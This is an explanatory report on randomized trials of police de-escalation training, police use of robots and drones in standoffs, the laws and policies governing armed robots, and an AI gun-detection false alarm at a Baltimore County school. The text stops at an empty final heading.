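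The researchers had to leave gun pointing out of the main analysis because officers had recorded it inconsistently. They got similar results when they included it for a shorter period with more consistent records. Flaws in a department's force reports affect a trial that relies on them, even when the randomization is sound.

Officers' attitudes improved right after training and then mostly slipped back. Immediately afterward, 69% called the course useful, but about four months later only 54% did. Their views on using force returned to where they had started, and their belief in talking suspects down fell below where it had been before training. Only their attitudes toward people in crisis stayed improved. In Louisville, the improvement in attitudes toward force lasted, while the improvement in attitudes toward people in crisis faded.

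Force stayed lower for 18 months even though the beliefs that were supposed to produce the change faded within four months. Officers may have kept the habits without the enthusiasm, helped by policy and by having to record in force reports which de-escalation tactics they tried. The drop in force may also have had causes other than ICAT. The follow-up survey can't show which explanation is right, because only about a third of eligible officers replied. Those who thought their colleagues supported ICAT kept more of their new attitudes, but only 32% thought so.

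### Sit-D: looking for another explanation

A Chicago course called Situational Decision-making, or Sit-D, focuses on how officers interpret a situation when deciding whether to use force. *A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025) describes an officer who meets a large man shouting in a dark alley and sees something glint in his hand. The officer may decide at once that it is a gun, but it could also be a bottle or a phone.

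In four four-hour sessions over several weeks, officers learn to notice when stress is making them rush and to recognize common mistakes, such as assuming the worst, taking behavior as a personal insult, and confirmation bias. They practice separating what they saw from what they inferred and asking, "What else could I be missing?" After simulator scenes, trainers go over the officers' reasoning with them.

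The trial had a much stronger randomized design than the ICAT trials. The researchers randomly assigned individual officers within the same unit and shift, 1,059 to Sit-D and 1,011 to a comparison group that took other department courses. Trained and untrained officers therefore worked the same streets in the same months.

Four months later both groups took a set of tests. In one, they watched a video of a traffic stop in which the driver jumps out of his car, and listed possible reasons. Sit-D officers gave a wider range, and more of them suggested that he might need help. In another, they decided from a photograph whether someone was committing a crime and then recalled the details. Sit-D officers remembered more that counted against their own answer, and they finished faster.

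In the simulator, Sit-D officers talked more to the people on screen and matched their actions more closely to the threat. J-PAL's *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025) reports that they were more likely to fire at people who posed a direct threat, but did not fire more often overall. This looks like better judgment, since greater caution alone would have made them fire less at everyone, including people about to shoot them. Sit-D officers also lowered the level of force they said they would use when people in the test videos stopped posing a deadly threat. Courts expect officers to reassess in this way between shots.

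In the first four months after training, Sit-D officers used nonlethal force 23% less often than the comparison group (about 29 versus 38 times per 1,000 officers a month). They also made 23% fewer discretionary arrests, for offenses such as disorderly conduct or disobeying an officer. Discretionary arrests of Black people fell by 28%. In Chicago, much of the difference in use of force between Black and White officers came from petty stops and arrests, so training that reduces them may reduce force by preventing struggles from starting.

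The evidence is weaker for force than for discretionary arrests, where the difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The reported rates work out to roughly 154 uses of force in the comparison group and 124 among Sit-D officers, a difference that is significant only at the 10% level. If Sit-D had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in between one in twenty and one in ten such trials.

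Both effects seemed to shrink over the following year. By months five to eight, Dube and colleagues could no longer distinguish the effect on force from zero, but they also could not show that it had shrunk. They could not test the effect on lethal force, because the 2,070 officers used it only 20 times in the year after training. Sit-D officers did not become less active on a combined measure that included gun recoveries, traffic stops and citations.

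### Better communication without less force

In some trials, training changed how officers talked to people but not how often they used force. For *Police de-escalation training and its effects on communication*, McLean, Bussey and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial in Virginia Beach and had observers code body-camera footage for how officers dealt with people. Trained officers communicated better but did not use less force. McLean and colleagues conclude that communication and force are less closely linked than designers of these courses assume, and recommend other methods for reducing force.

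Nix, one of the researchers, adds in *Does De-Escalation Training Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?* that force is rare and depends on much besides communication, such as the kind of call and what the other person does. Because force is rare, a trial can easily miss a real effect. Even with more than 2,000 officers, the Chicago trial could barely detect a 23% drop.

In early 2020, the police department in Tempe, Arizona, randomly chose squads for a ten-hour de-escalation course, with 109 officers in trained squads and 107 in the others. According to CNA's *The Design, Delivery, and Evaluation of Police De-escalation Training* (2024), trained officers were more likely to use de-escalation and to control their own emotions. But White, Orosco and Watts (2023) found that force declined in both groups, probably because of the pandemic. Without a control group, a before-and-after comparison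 would have made the course look responsible for the whole decline. Trained officers did use less of some kinds of force that are likely to cause injury.

In an earlier randomized trial in Fayetteville, North Carolina, and Tucson, Arizona, a course called T3 (Tact, Tactics, and Trust) improved officers' attitudes but did not discernibly change their behavior. Isaza, McManus and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Police Use of Force De-escalation Training*, surveyed 62 University of Cincinnati police officers before ICAT, right after it and four months later. Answers to six of eleven questions about force moved in the intended direction right after the course, but only one was still clearly better four months later. The researchers could not study behavior, for which attitudes are a poor substitute, because the campus police used force too seldom.

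The result from England is more encouraging. Researchers used a stepped-wedge trial to test the College of Policing's redesigned national officer safety training in one force. Tactical Science's *Training Changed. Force Dropped. No Added Risk to Officers* reports that use of force fell. The lead researcher, Michael Sanders, told Blue Line that the next step is to test such training in places like the United States, where police use force very differently.

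No existing synthesis resolves these differences. *Effectiveness of Reform Efforts Focused on Police Use of Force and Complaints*, by the research organization AIR, pooled 18 studies of 27 American reforms, from training to body cameras. The studies date from 2000 to 2021, so they don't include the Indianapolis or Virginia Beach trials.

Changes in arrests may explain part of the disagreement. City Journal's *Police De-Escalation Training* describes research suggesting that such training might reduce force only when it also reduces arrests. Louisville, Indianapolis and Chicago fit that pattern. Whether fewer arrests are a benefit depends on which arrests officers stop making. Officers who no longer arrest people for swearing at them avoid likely struggles with little harm to public safety, but avoiding violent suspects does not make anyone safer.

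### Does hesitation endanger officers?

Critics say that de-escalation training teaches officers to respond slowly to people who may attack them. Niskanen Center's *Re-Thinking Police De-Escalation Training* (2026) presents this concern alongside the case for training. The objection is serious because the Spokane officers needed more than a second to fire at a weapon they could already see. Many officers share this concern. Before ICAT, the Cincinnati officers were on average neutral about the statement that holding back force when it is legal puts officers at risk. Their agreement dropped after the course and was still lower four months later, the only one of the eleven answers on force to follow this pattern.

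The trials provide no evidence that training increases officer injuries. Officer injuries fell in Louisville, although that estimate is shaky. In Chicago, Sit-D officers took about 0.6 days off a month for on-duty injuries, versus 1.2 in the comparison group. In Indianapolis, the estimated effect was 3% more incidents with an injured officer, with a plausible range from 11% fewer to 19% more, so a moderate increase is possible.

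In Indianapolis, force fell by about a fifth while injuries to officers held steady, so the share of force incidents in which an officer was hurt must have risen, by roughly a quarter on the central estimates. Critics could cite that rise. Officers may have resolved the easier encounters by talking, so that a larger share of the remaining force incidents were hard fights. In that case, the average use of force would look more dangerous, but an officer would be no more likely to get hurt on a given shift. Or officers who waited may have ended up in worse fights. Engel and colleagues had no data on how serious the injuries were, and they recommend studying officer injuries more closely.

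ICAT allows officers to act immediately when someone attacks. *Critical Decision-Making Model*, a set of course slides, responds to the complaint that nobody can work through five steps in a crisis by noting that "nothing prevents officers from taking immediate action". Distance and cover are supposed to make waiting safer, so an officer who delays at arm's length is not following the training. Charles Byers, the man with the hatchet, was about 25 feet away and backing up when Officer Painter fired. At the speed in the trainers' rule, Byers could have covered that distance in under two seconds, and every 14 feet that the officers moved back would have added another second.

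The Sit-D tests are also evidence against the idea that thinking of alternatives slows people down, since trained officers were faster on the photograph task and more likely to fire when someone posed a direct threat. But officers face no physical danger in a simulator. Critics most fear that an officer will be killed while waiting, which is too rare for any of these trials to detect. Even the injuries the trials count are often minor, and about 60% of those to Louisville officers needed no medical attention.

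Supervisors in Indianapolis described another kind of hesitation. Officers were phoning them for guidance five to 15 times a shift, and one supervisor had received 19 calls in a recent shift. The supervisors blamed inexperience and fear of liability, and thought their officers were well prepared.

### Time, distance and rapport

Some de-escalation tactics can work even if the person doesn't trust the officer or understand English. The officer can step back, get behind a car, close a door between them or wait for a colleague. These tactics depend on how much space there is and how fast the person can cross it. They work poorly in a hallway, and distance alone offers little protection against a gun. They also fail if the person is hurting someone else, because waiting lets the harm continue.

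Listening, showing sympathy and earning trust depend on how the person responds, and someone who is deaf, delirious or terrified of police may not respond at all. Blue Line quotes the view that departments need officers from a range of communities who can speak the language of the people they help. Building rapport also takes longer than shouting an order, so officers usually need distance and cover first. PERF teaches officers to use position to gain time, then use that time to keep talking.

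Indianapolis offers a rough picture of what officers do in practice. From July 2023 to the end of 2024, officers who used force also recorded what they had tried:

| Tactic that officers reported | Share of force reports |
|---|---|
| Verbal commands or options | 95.5% |
| Creating distance | 45.1% |
| Using a barrier | 34.2% |
| Taking additional time | 33.8% |
| Showing compassion or empathy | 14.4% |
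| Using a drone | 1.5% |

The table cannot show which tactics work, because force reports leave out encounters in which patience or kindness prevented force. Officers also had a reason to report trying something, since the department expects it. Still, they reported commands much more often than compassion, and a command by itself builds little rapport.

None of these trials taught distance to one group of officers and listening to another, so nobody knows how much each contributes. The Virginia Beach results are a reason not to expect too much from communication training alone. Louisville and Indianapolis taught positioning and communication together, and Sit-D mainly taught officers to question their first impression, which can help before anyone has spoken. A machine could provide some of the distance, as camera drones already do. But listening calms a person only if he believes that someone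 is listening, and he may not believe that of a robot.

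## Robots and drones that have applied force, and the rules they operate under

American police have used robots or drones against people in only a handful of documented cases. Sending in a remote-controlled robot can keep an officer out of the room altogether, while stepping behind a car gains a few seconds.

### The killing in Dallas

On July 7, 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army veteran, opened fire as a march against police shootings was ending in downtown Dallas. He killed five officers and wounded nine others. Police trapped him on the second floor of El Centro College, around the corner from a narrow hallway. His rifle rounds easily went through the drywall that officers were sheltering behind.

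WFAA (2021), a Dallas television station, reconstructed the standoff from interviews and police video. Larry Gordon, a police negotiator, talked with Johnson for four hours. Johnson told officers that he had planted bombs and dared them to come down the hallway. According to Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush* (2026), Gordon offered him a chance to tell his story to television crews, and Johnson replied, "I've said enough with this rifle."

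The tactical team considered several ways to end the standoff. A .50-caliber rifle was too dangerous to fire inside the college, and officers who rappelled down the building or came through the ceiling would have been exposed. The team also rejected waiting, because Johnson could have charged at them. Chief David Brown said using a sniper would also have put more officers in danger (Dallas Observer, *Chief Brown, on CNN, Describes Choice to Use Robot to End Standoff*).

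Senior Corporal Jeremy Borchardt and others then proposed putting explosives on a bomb-disposal robot. Brown said they had improvised the plan in 15 or 20 minutes. DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016) reports that Brown approved it after asking how much explosive they would use, and that his only guidance was "Don't bring the building down." Two students were hiding in the college during the standoff.

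Officers loaded about a pound of C-4 onto the robot. Johnson had heard that the robot was carrying a phone. Borchardt drove it down the hallway and saw through its camera that Johnson was crouching with his rifle up. Johnson then almost lay down in front of the robot, and Borchardt thought Johnson was expecting officers to attack from behind it. Borchardt pressed the detonator twice and nothing happened. As he pressed it a third time, a teammate pressed a backup, and the explosion killed Johnson.

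Borchardt had to interpret that last movement from a video feed. In another standoff, a man who lies down in front of a robot might be giving up. Johnson's raised rifle made that unlikely, but even people who heard him for hours disagreed about his state of mind. Brown described him as delusional, while Gordon thought he was lucid and determined.

MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* (2016) found that the Dallas police department's training material for the robot consisted of seven slides from 2003, none of which covered using it as a weapon.

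Marjorie Cohn, a law professor, argued that police could have waited Johnson out if he put nobody in immediate danger. The Dallas Observer considered this the most coherent objection, but answered that his bomb threat endangered anyone near him. Mayor Mike Rawlings said that Johnson had been offered the chance to come out safely and that police later found bomb-making equipment at his home. The Washington Times (2016) reported that other critics asked why Brown had not used the robot in a nonlethal way.

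Under a necessity standard, the case would depend on whether officers could have pulled back out of the rifle's reach and still kept Johnson contained. The official review did not publicly answer that. In January 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers. Prosecutors must take every police shooting to a grand jury, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. A grand jury decides whether to bring criminal charges, so its decision does not show whether police had a safer option. KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) reports that officials withheld the ballistic reports and the transcripts of the negotiations.

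For almost five years after the first killing by an American police robot, outsiders had to rely mainly on what the police said about it. WFAA asked for the investigation file in October 2018. The city resisted, and although the Texas attorney general sided with the station, police did not release most of the video until 2021.

### Explosives, irritants and a magnet

Police in Maine have twice used robots to place explosives meant for a building rather than a person. *Police can now legally use killer robots* (Har and Lauer, 2022) describes a standoff in Dixmont in June 2018. Police intended to knock down an outside wall of a house, but the blast collapsed the roof. The man inside was shot twice after the explosion and survived. He later pleaded no contest to reckless conduct with a firearm, and the state settled his lawsuit over the explosives.

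In April 2020, Maine police used an explosive charge to blow the door off a home. The suspect came out through the doorway and fired a weapon, and police shot and killed him. The official report on his death covered only the gunfire, not whether blowing off the door had been a sensible way to begin.

A case in Albuquerque, New Mexico, shows that force meant to be less lethal can kill someone police weren't looking for. On July 6, 2022, a SWAT team surrounded a house to arrest 27-year-old Qiaunt Kelley. Daily Kos' *They started throwing gas bombs* quotes a police statement that officers used a drone and robots to see who was inside and to "activate powder irritants". A man police took to be Kelley opened the back door and lay on his back. Officers told him to stand up. He sat instead, and when they set off a flash device to make him comply, he went back inside.

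The house caught fire. Kelley came out with burns, and a teenager, Brett Rosenau, was found dead inside. The New Mexico Attorney General (2022) reviewed the case at the police chief's request and treated the irritant device as a possible cause of the fire. According to the ACLU of New Mexico, the review concluded that the death was "avoidable" and that officers had other nonlethal options. Police also threw irritants into the house by hand, so a device carried by a robot may not have started the fire.

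The Sacramento County case ended much better. On June 18, 2026, deputies surrounded a home where a wanted parolee was hiding. Someone had reportedly seen him with a gun earlier, and he was not answering negotiators, according to CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff*. A drone found him motionless in a corner of the garage with a knife in his hand. Deputies thought he was either playing dead or lying in wait.

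According to NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026), the team then taped a magnet made for recovering vehicles to a drone, and the lead pilot, Deputy Tom Lee, flew it within inches of the man and pulled the knife away. Because the man did not react, deputies concluded that he was in an altered state of consciousness and was not setting an ambush. They sent in a robot dog to clear debris, then a live police dog, which bit him.

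The only reported injury came after the drone had taken the knife and shown that the man was barely conscious. Deputies may still have worried about the gun. But better information from a robot does not make officers wait, and waiting was a good option here because the man in the garage could not respond to orders.

### Who decided, and what five cases can show

| Case | What the machine did | Who decided on force | What followed |
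|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2016 | Carried explosives to a gunman | Tactical officers proposed it, and the chief approved | Grand jury brought no charges |
| Dixmont, Maine, 2018 | Placed explosives at a wall | Police at the standoff | State settled a lawsuit; its review of tactics was unfinished in December 2022 |
| Maine, 2020 | Placed explosives at a door | Police at the standoff | Official report covered only the gunfire |
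| Albuquerque, 2022 | Set off irritants in a house | Police at the standoff | Attorney general's review called the death avoidable |
| Sacramento County, 2026 | Took a knife with a magnet | Deputies at the standoff | Sheriff's office published the video |

None of these machines identified a threat or chose a response, so the cases are evidence about people using force at a distance. They provide no evidence of how well software would make those decisions.

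The known cases also can't be used to calculate a failure rate. There is no known public count of how often police use robots this way, so some cases are probably missing, and the known ones are not a fair sample. Cases are more likely to become known if someone died, which brings an investigation, or if the robot succeeded, which may bring publicity. Bindman noted, for example, that the Sacramento video came with the theme from "Mission: Impossible". A robot that sprayed an irritant into a room and hurt nobody might attract no attention.

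Even if the list of five were complete and all five had gone perfectly, it would be too short to rule out a high failure rate. With a true failure rate of 45%, five successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

The cases show some ways remote force can go wrong. In Dallas, the operator had full control of the robot but could not make the detonator work. In Dixmont, the charge did far more damage than police had planned. Mark Lomax, a former head of the National Tactical Officers Association, told Har and Lauer that police often have better options than robots when they need lethal force, because bombs can harm other people and buildings.

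### Cities that changed their minds

Few places had rules for armed robots before a California law began requiring police to list their military-style equipment and get approval at public meetings for how they use it. By late 2022 more than 500 departments were seeking approval, but only Oakland and San Francisco had publicly discussed robots that use force.

Oakland police dropped the idea of arming robots with shotguns after public opposition. They kept a plan to equip them with pepper spray.

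In San Francisco, Supervisor Aaron Peskin initially proposed banning robots from using force against anyone. The police department said it did not want robots with guns, but it did want to be able to attach explosives to robots to break through barricades or disorient a suspect. On November 29, 2022, the Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police kill with robots when lives were at stake. Only a few high-ranking officers could give permission, and only after police had tried other force and de-escalation or concluded that these would not work.

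A commander could satisfy the last condition with a judgment instead of an attempt, so it was weaker than it may sound. Brown's decision in Dallas would probably have met all the conditions.

A week later the board reversed itself. Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022) reports that supervisors barred police from using robots for deadly force and sent the question back to a committee, so the policy could still change. Supervisor Gordon Mar, who switched sides, had become uneasy about the precedent for other cities. The department had about a dozen working ground robots and had never used one to deliver explosives.

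Both cities decided against lethal robots but left room for less-lethal ones. Matthew Guariglia, a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, considers this a serious gap. His *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (2026) calls for rules that cover drones as well as robots and that also prohibit Tasers, pepper spray, rubber bullets and deliberate collisions. Use of force initially rose after Chicago issued more Tasers, which is a reason to take the gap seriously.

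The New Orleans police changed their rule without a public vote. 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* traces the sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 7, 2024 | Drone manual prohibits weapons of any kind |
| April 16, 2026 | A police captain tells the city council that the drones are unarmed |
| June 21, 2026 | Revised manual allows weapons if the police superintendent approves in writing |
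| June 24, 2026 | Council votes 4 to 3 to spend $250,000 on expanding a drone program in the French Quarter |
| June 30, 2026 | The revised manual disappears from the department's website |
| July 1, 2026 | New manual prohibits weapons and hazardous materials |

Eye on Surveillance, a local activist group, noticed the June wording and began calling council members. The department said that the June manual was a draft, that the July version was its policy, and that it had no plans to arm its drones. It did not explain how the draft came to be published.

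The 2024 manual already had a flat prohibition, so somebody must have replaced it with an exception. The reason may have been innocent, since police departments often borrow language from templates. Police assured the council that the drones would not be armed, and the council then approved the money while the looser wording was online.

### Pepper-gel drones in schools

The first American program to station drones with weapons inside buildings is in schools, and a private company runs it. Axon, which makes the Taser, had announced a similar plan for a Taser-armed drone in June 2022, soon after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. It paused the project within days amid a public backlash, and nine of the twelve members of its ethics board resigned.

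Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, makes the new drones, called Campus Guardian Angel. They flash strobe lights, sound sirens, spray pepper gel and can ram a person at up to 50 miles an hour. They can also break through windows and have a speakerphone for talking with teachers and police, according to Von Quednow (2026) in *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting*. At least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado are getting them, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Some schools installing pepper-spraying drones to help stop active school shooters* (2026). LaGrone (2026) reports in *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* that Florida is the first state to fund and test such a program.

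The drones stay at the school, and the company says teachers can activate them in an emergency. Its pilots then fly them remotely from Austin, according to CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026). A teacher who may have heard only a bang therefore starts the response, and a pilot in another state decides whom to hit.

Among schools publicly known to be adopting drones for use against attackers, Deltona High School in Volusia County, Florida, is the furthest along. In late July, WFTV's *New drone safety system could soon expand to Florida schools* (2026) reported that its system could be coming soon. Roebuck's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026) reported that the school had installed it by October 14. The company behind the system aims for its drones to reach an attacker within 15 seconds. No school is publicly known to have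 used the drones on a real attacker.

At 50 miles an hour a drone covers about 73 feet a second, so it could fly roughly 1,100 feet in 15 seconds, and speed is not the main obstacle. Within those 15 seconds the pilot also has to connect, find the right hallway and identify the attacker. That could be difficult if a school police officer, a plainclothes deputy or a teacher who has just wrestled a gun away is also there and armed.

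Mithril has tested how the drones might work alongside police, but there is no publicly known independent trial. EFF points out that the online demonstrations show drones crashing into stationary mannequins. It also asks what happens if the attacker shoots at a small moving drone while students are running away behind it. Parents and other critics also worry about misidentification.

Researchers could answer some of these questions without waiting for a shooting. Role-players could act out school emergencies, including false alarms and scenes with an armed officer, while the company's pilots responded from Austin without knowing which scene they were in. Researchers could then measure how often pilots struck the wrong person and how long they took to find the right one. False alarms deserve particular attention because shootings are so rare at any one school that most activations may be mistakes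 or drills.

It is also unclear which legal standard would apply to the pilots. The Fourth Amendment limits the government, so a court would first have to decide whether a company employee working for a public school was acting on the government's behalf.

### Federal and state law

The main federal limit is a 2018 act of Congress that prohibits flying a drone that carries a "dangerous weapon" unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes it. The act uses a definition from criminal law, under which a dangerous weapon is a thing used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious bodily injury.

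The rule clearly covers a drone with a gun or a bomb. It almost certainly does not cover one with a strobe light or a magnet, and it probably does not cover one with pepper gel. A drone with a Taser could be argued either way. The rule does not apply to ground robots, so it would not have stopped the Dallas police. The FAA also does not generally regulate flights inside buildings, where the school drones operate.

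Guariglia told 404 Media that he could not see how arming police drones could be legal. He also warned against relying on the federal rule, because police have been getting exemptions from another rule requiring operators to keep their drones in sight.

States differ on whether police may use armed robots and drones. North Dakota's 2015 law bars police from arming drones with lethal weapons but not with less-lethal ones. Governing reports that a Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots and drones failed in the 2023–2024 session. California's legislature passed a similar ban, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that police sometimes need remotely operated robots to deliver less-lethal force. A New York bill would go further than either by also prohibiting unarmed police robots that might injure someone.

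The New York bill is so broad that a strict reading could rule out the robots police use to inspect bombs, since almost any heavy robot might injure someone. The Policing Project takes a middle position and supports a moratorium on force by robots. Its researchers don't rule out that arming a robot could someday be appropriate, but they don't think the present evidence justifies it.

Guariglia writes in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (November 30, 2026) that no laws protect Americans from police using armed drones and robots. That is too sweeping, given the FAA rule and laws like North Dakota's. The claim is closer to true for ground robots and less-lethal weapons, which police and companies have shown the most interest in using.

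### Department rules and company promises

Police departments write their own rules where the law has none. One of the most detailed is the New York Police Department's *Remote Controlled Robots* (February 4, 2026), which covers three ground robots, including a four-legged one nicknamed Digidog. In 2021 the department returned a leased robot dog early after a public outcry.

Under the policy, the robots carry no weapons and are not for "offensive or enforcement actions". Officers may not use them for routine patrol, crowd control or immobilizing a suspect. A supervisor in a specialist unit decides whether a robot is appropriate, and a trained operator at the scene controls it by hand throughout. The robots have arms that can grip and lift objects, but the policy does not address whether an operator could use an arm to take a knife from somebody's hand, as the deputies in Sacramento did with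 a magnet.

The NYPD logs the time, place, purpose and operator of each robot deployment, and who authorized it, but does not record the robots' video or sound. This protects the privacy of people whose homes the robots enter. But if a robot injured someone, investigators would know who was driving it and would have to judge what the driver saw without the footage. In *Barnes*, by contrast, a dashboard recording let the courts time events to the second.

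A manufacturer's promise can change as quickly as the police department's rule did in New Orleans. In 2020 Skydio, an American company that sells drones to the New Orleans police and many other departments, promised not to put weapons on its drones. In a podcast interview on June 15, 2026, its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had "gotten some things wrong" in leading people to think it would stop the military from arming them. He thought the people risking their lives should make that choice.

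EFF reads this as a signal that Skydio will not restrict what its customers do. The question was about the military, so applying Bry's answer to police is an inference. His words also fit the narrow wording of the old promise, since a company can decline to mount weapons itself and still let buyers do it. But his reasoning applies equally to police departments. Skydio did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment.

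### Unarmed drones in large numbers

Police mostly fly unarmed camera drones. The Los Angeles Police Department counts about 1,500 American police agencies with drone programs. More and more want to send drones to emergency calls, as Chula Vista does. According to Techdirt, the FAA granted 976 waivers for such programs between 2018 and April 2025, then simplified the process and issued more in the next ten months than in the previous seven years. A waiver only gives permission, so there are fewer working programs than waivers.

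Yucaipa, California, began a program that sends drones to calls on May 28, 2026. In its first weeks, drones went to more than 100 calls and arrived before deputies at 71% of them. The sheriff's department credited the drones with contributing to 12 arrests and helping to find a young person in a mental health crisis. These figures do not show whether deputies used less force as a result. Measuring that would require a comparison with similar calls that had no drone.

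Arming such a drone might be cheap and simple. The Sacramento drone was a DJI Avata 2, a $999 hobbyist model (DroneXL, 2026), which deputies modified with a magnet and tape. After Dallas, the law article *Policing Police Robots* considered a future of sophisticated, cheap and widespread police robots. The drones are already cheap and are becoming widespread.

Written rules have not always kept up with practice, even in San Francisco, the city that had the most public argument about robots. Its police began flying drones regularly in 2024. Lipton and Hussain (2026) wrote in September, in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, that the department had since expanded drone use beyond its documented policy and avoided state and local oversight. The department has proposed a new policy.

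## Automated weapon alerts that send armed officers

Software that warns police about guns is far more common than any armed robot. Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells a program that checks security-camera video for firearms. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, the company says more than 600 schools in 50 districts have installed it. The program applies no force itself, but if it sends a false alert and nobody stops it, officers arrive expecting a gun. In Taylor's simulator, a false report of a gun more than doubled mistaken shootings.

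### From camera frame to patrol car

This kind of gun detector uses a school's existing cameras. Software takes still frames from the video and searches them for people and the objects around them. A classifier, a program that has learned from example pictures what guns tend to look like, scores each object. If the score is above a set threshold, the software sends the image to a human reviewer.

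Omnilert's monitoring staff review the image first. If they think it shows a gun, they send it to the school district with a short video and the camera's location. In Baltimore County, Maryland, trained staff in the district's safety department then either cancel the alert or confirm it and notify the police, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

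A classifier's score of 90% means a nine in ten chance that the object is a gun only if about nine in ten objects with that score have turned out to be guns. That share depends on where the cameras are. If a developer sets the scores using test pictures, half of which show guns, the scores will be much too high for a school, where students carry phones, drinks and snacks all day.

The software also checks so many camera images that even a low error rate can produce many false flags. Baltimore County connected more than 7,000 cameras. As an illustration, software that checked one frame a second from 7,000 cameras for ten hours a day would check 252 million frames, and an error rate of one in a million would produce about 250 false flags daily. Developers can reduce that number by requiring an object to look like a gun in several frames in a row, but the software may then miss a gun that is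 visible only briefly.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On October 20, 2025, sixteen-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice, eating Doritos that his coach had given him. The school district later published a timeline of what followed. The four students, who are Black, sued in November 2026. *Police drew guns on teens eating Doritos* (Winer, 2026) describes their complaint in detail. No court has ruled on their claims.

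| Time | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert after its reviewers take the object for a gun | District and company |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it | District |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school | District |
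| 7:19 | The principal texts two district officials that a student "looks like he's armed" | Complaint |
| 7:21 | Police send officers to a "report of a suspicious person with a weapon" | Complaint |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | District |

Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026) reports that six police cars were at the school by 7:21. The district's time of 7:23 is more likely because it fits the complaint's own dispatch time.

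The students said eight officers came, several with guns drawn. The officers ordered all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, according to *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026). Allen told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that he had already put the empty bag in his pocket. If he had pulled it out to show the officers, he would have done much the same thing as the man in Taylor's simulator. One officer allegedly thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

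### Which step failed

The classifier mistook the bag for a gun, with a score of 90% according to the complaint, and Omnilert's reviewers then made the same mistake. Allen, who saw the image that night, said it looked like a bag of chips. A company spokesman, Blake Mitchell, said it still looked like a gun to most people, and blamed the lighting, the color of the bag and the way Allen was holding it.

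The third check worked, because the district's reviewers saw within two minutes that there was no gun. Under the district's procedure, that should have ended the matter. But the district also sent alerts to principals "for awareness purposes", so principals could bring in the police without going through the reviewers. The principal, Kate Smith, did so 11 minutes after the cancellation.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated how Smith missed the cancellation. She had opened a link in the text message, watched the video and enlarged it. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message, The Banner reported. Smith told investigators she noticed it only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

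The police could also have caught the error. Ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked for the county police, and according to the complaint they had all received the cancellation before anyone sent a car. The resource officer called the local precinct because it was after school hours. Apparently nobody there checked the report against the alert system.

According to the complaint, the resource officer texted Smith that the object in the image "looks like a blue gun", and she replied, "Right, but maybe not." The officers heard only that a person had a weapon, not that there was doubt about the image. The dispatcher in the Tamir Rice case also left out the caller's remark that the pistol was "probably fake".

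WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes officers looking at the image together after the search, when several concluded that it looked more like a bag. They already knew what Allen had been holding, so this is weak evidence of what they would have thought on the way there. The judgment of the district's reviewers is better evidence, because they rejected the image before anyone had searched him.

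The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to send an alert so that people could check it. That description fits the first two minutes, but the district also relied on the system to notify people that an alert was over, and that part failed.

### What the review changed

The district's first response was mostly training. It promised to remind staff each year how alerts work, told administrators to take concerns directly to senior district officials, and had police remind resource officers of after-hours procedures. The district says all administrators and police partners were retrained in November 2025. The inspector general could not confirm that staff had received the original in-person training, because nobody produced attendance logs.

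The inspector general's recommendations include reconsidering how many people receive alerts, and having staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district said it would adopt the recommendations. Charles County, also in Maryland, already sends alerts only to its security team. Its security director, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that his district had had no false positives. His team screens alerts before involving police, so he may mean that no false alert has got past them.

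Sending alerts to fewer people would probably have prevented the Kenwood stop, and training might have. But it would also leave fewer people able to act if the security team is slow or wrong about a real gun. It would be safer to let principals see alerts but require the police to check an alert's current status before sending officers.

The inspector general also found that the software "did not show any bias", since it considers moving objects and not a person's race or gender. But a program that ignores race can still make more mistakes with, for example, dark hands in poor light, and checking for this would require comparing false alarms across groups. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, raised that possibility and also asked whether the principal would have called police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

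The students want a court to bar the county and its schools from using such systems until adequate procedures exist for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee, the civil rights group representing them.

### Why most alerts about rare guns are false

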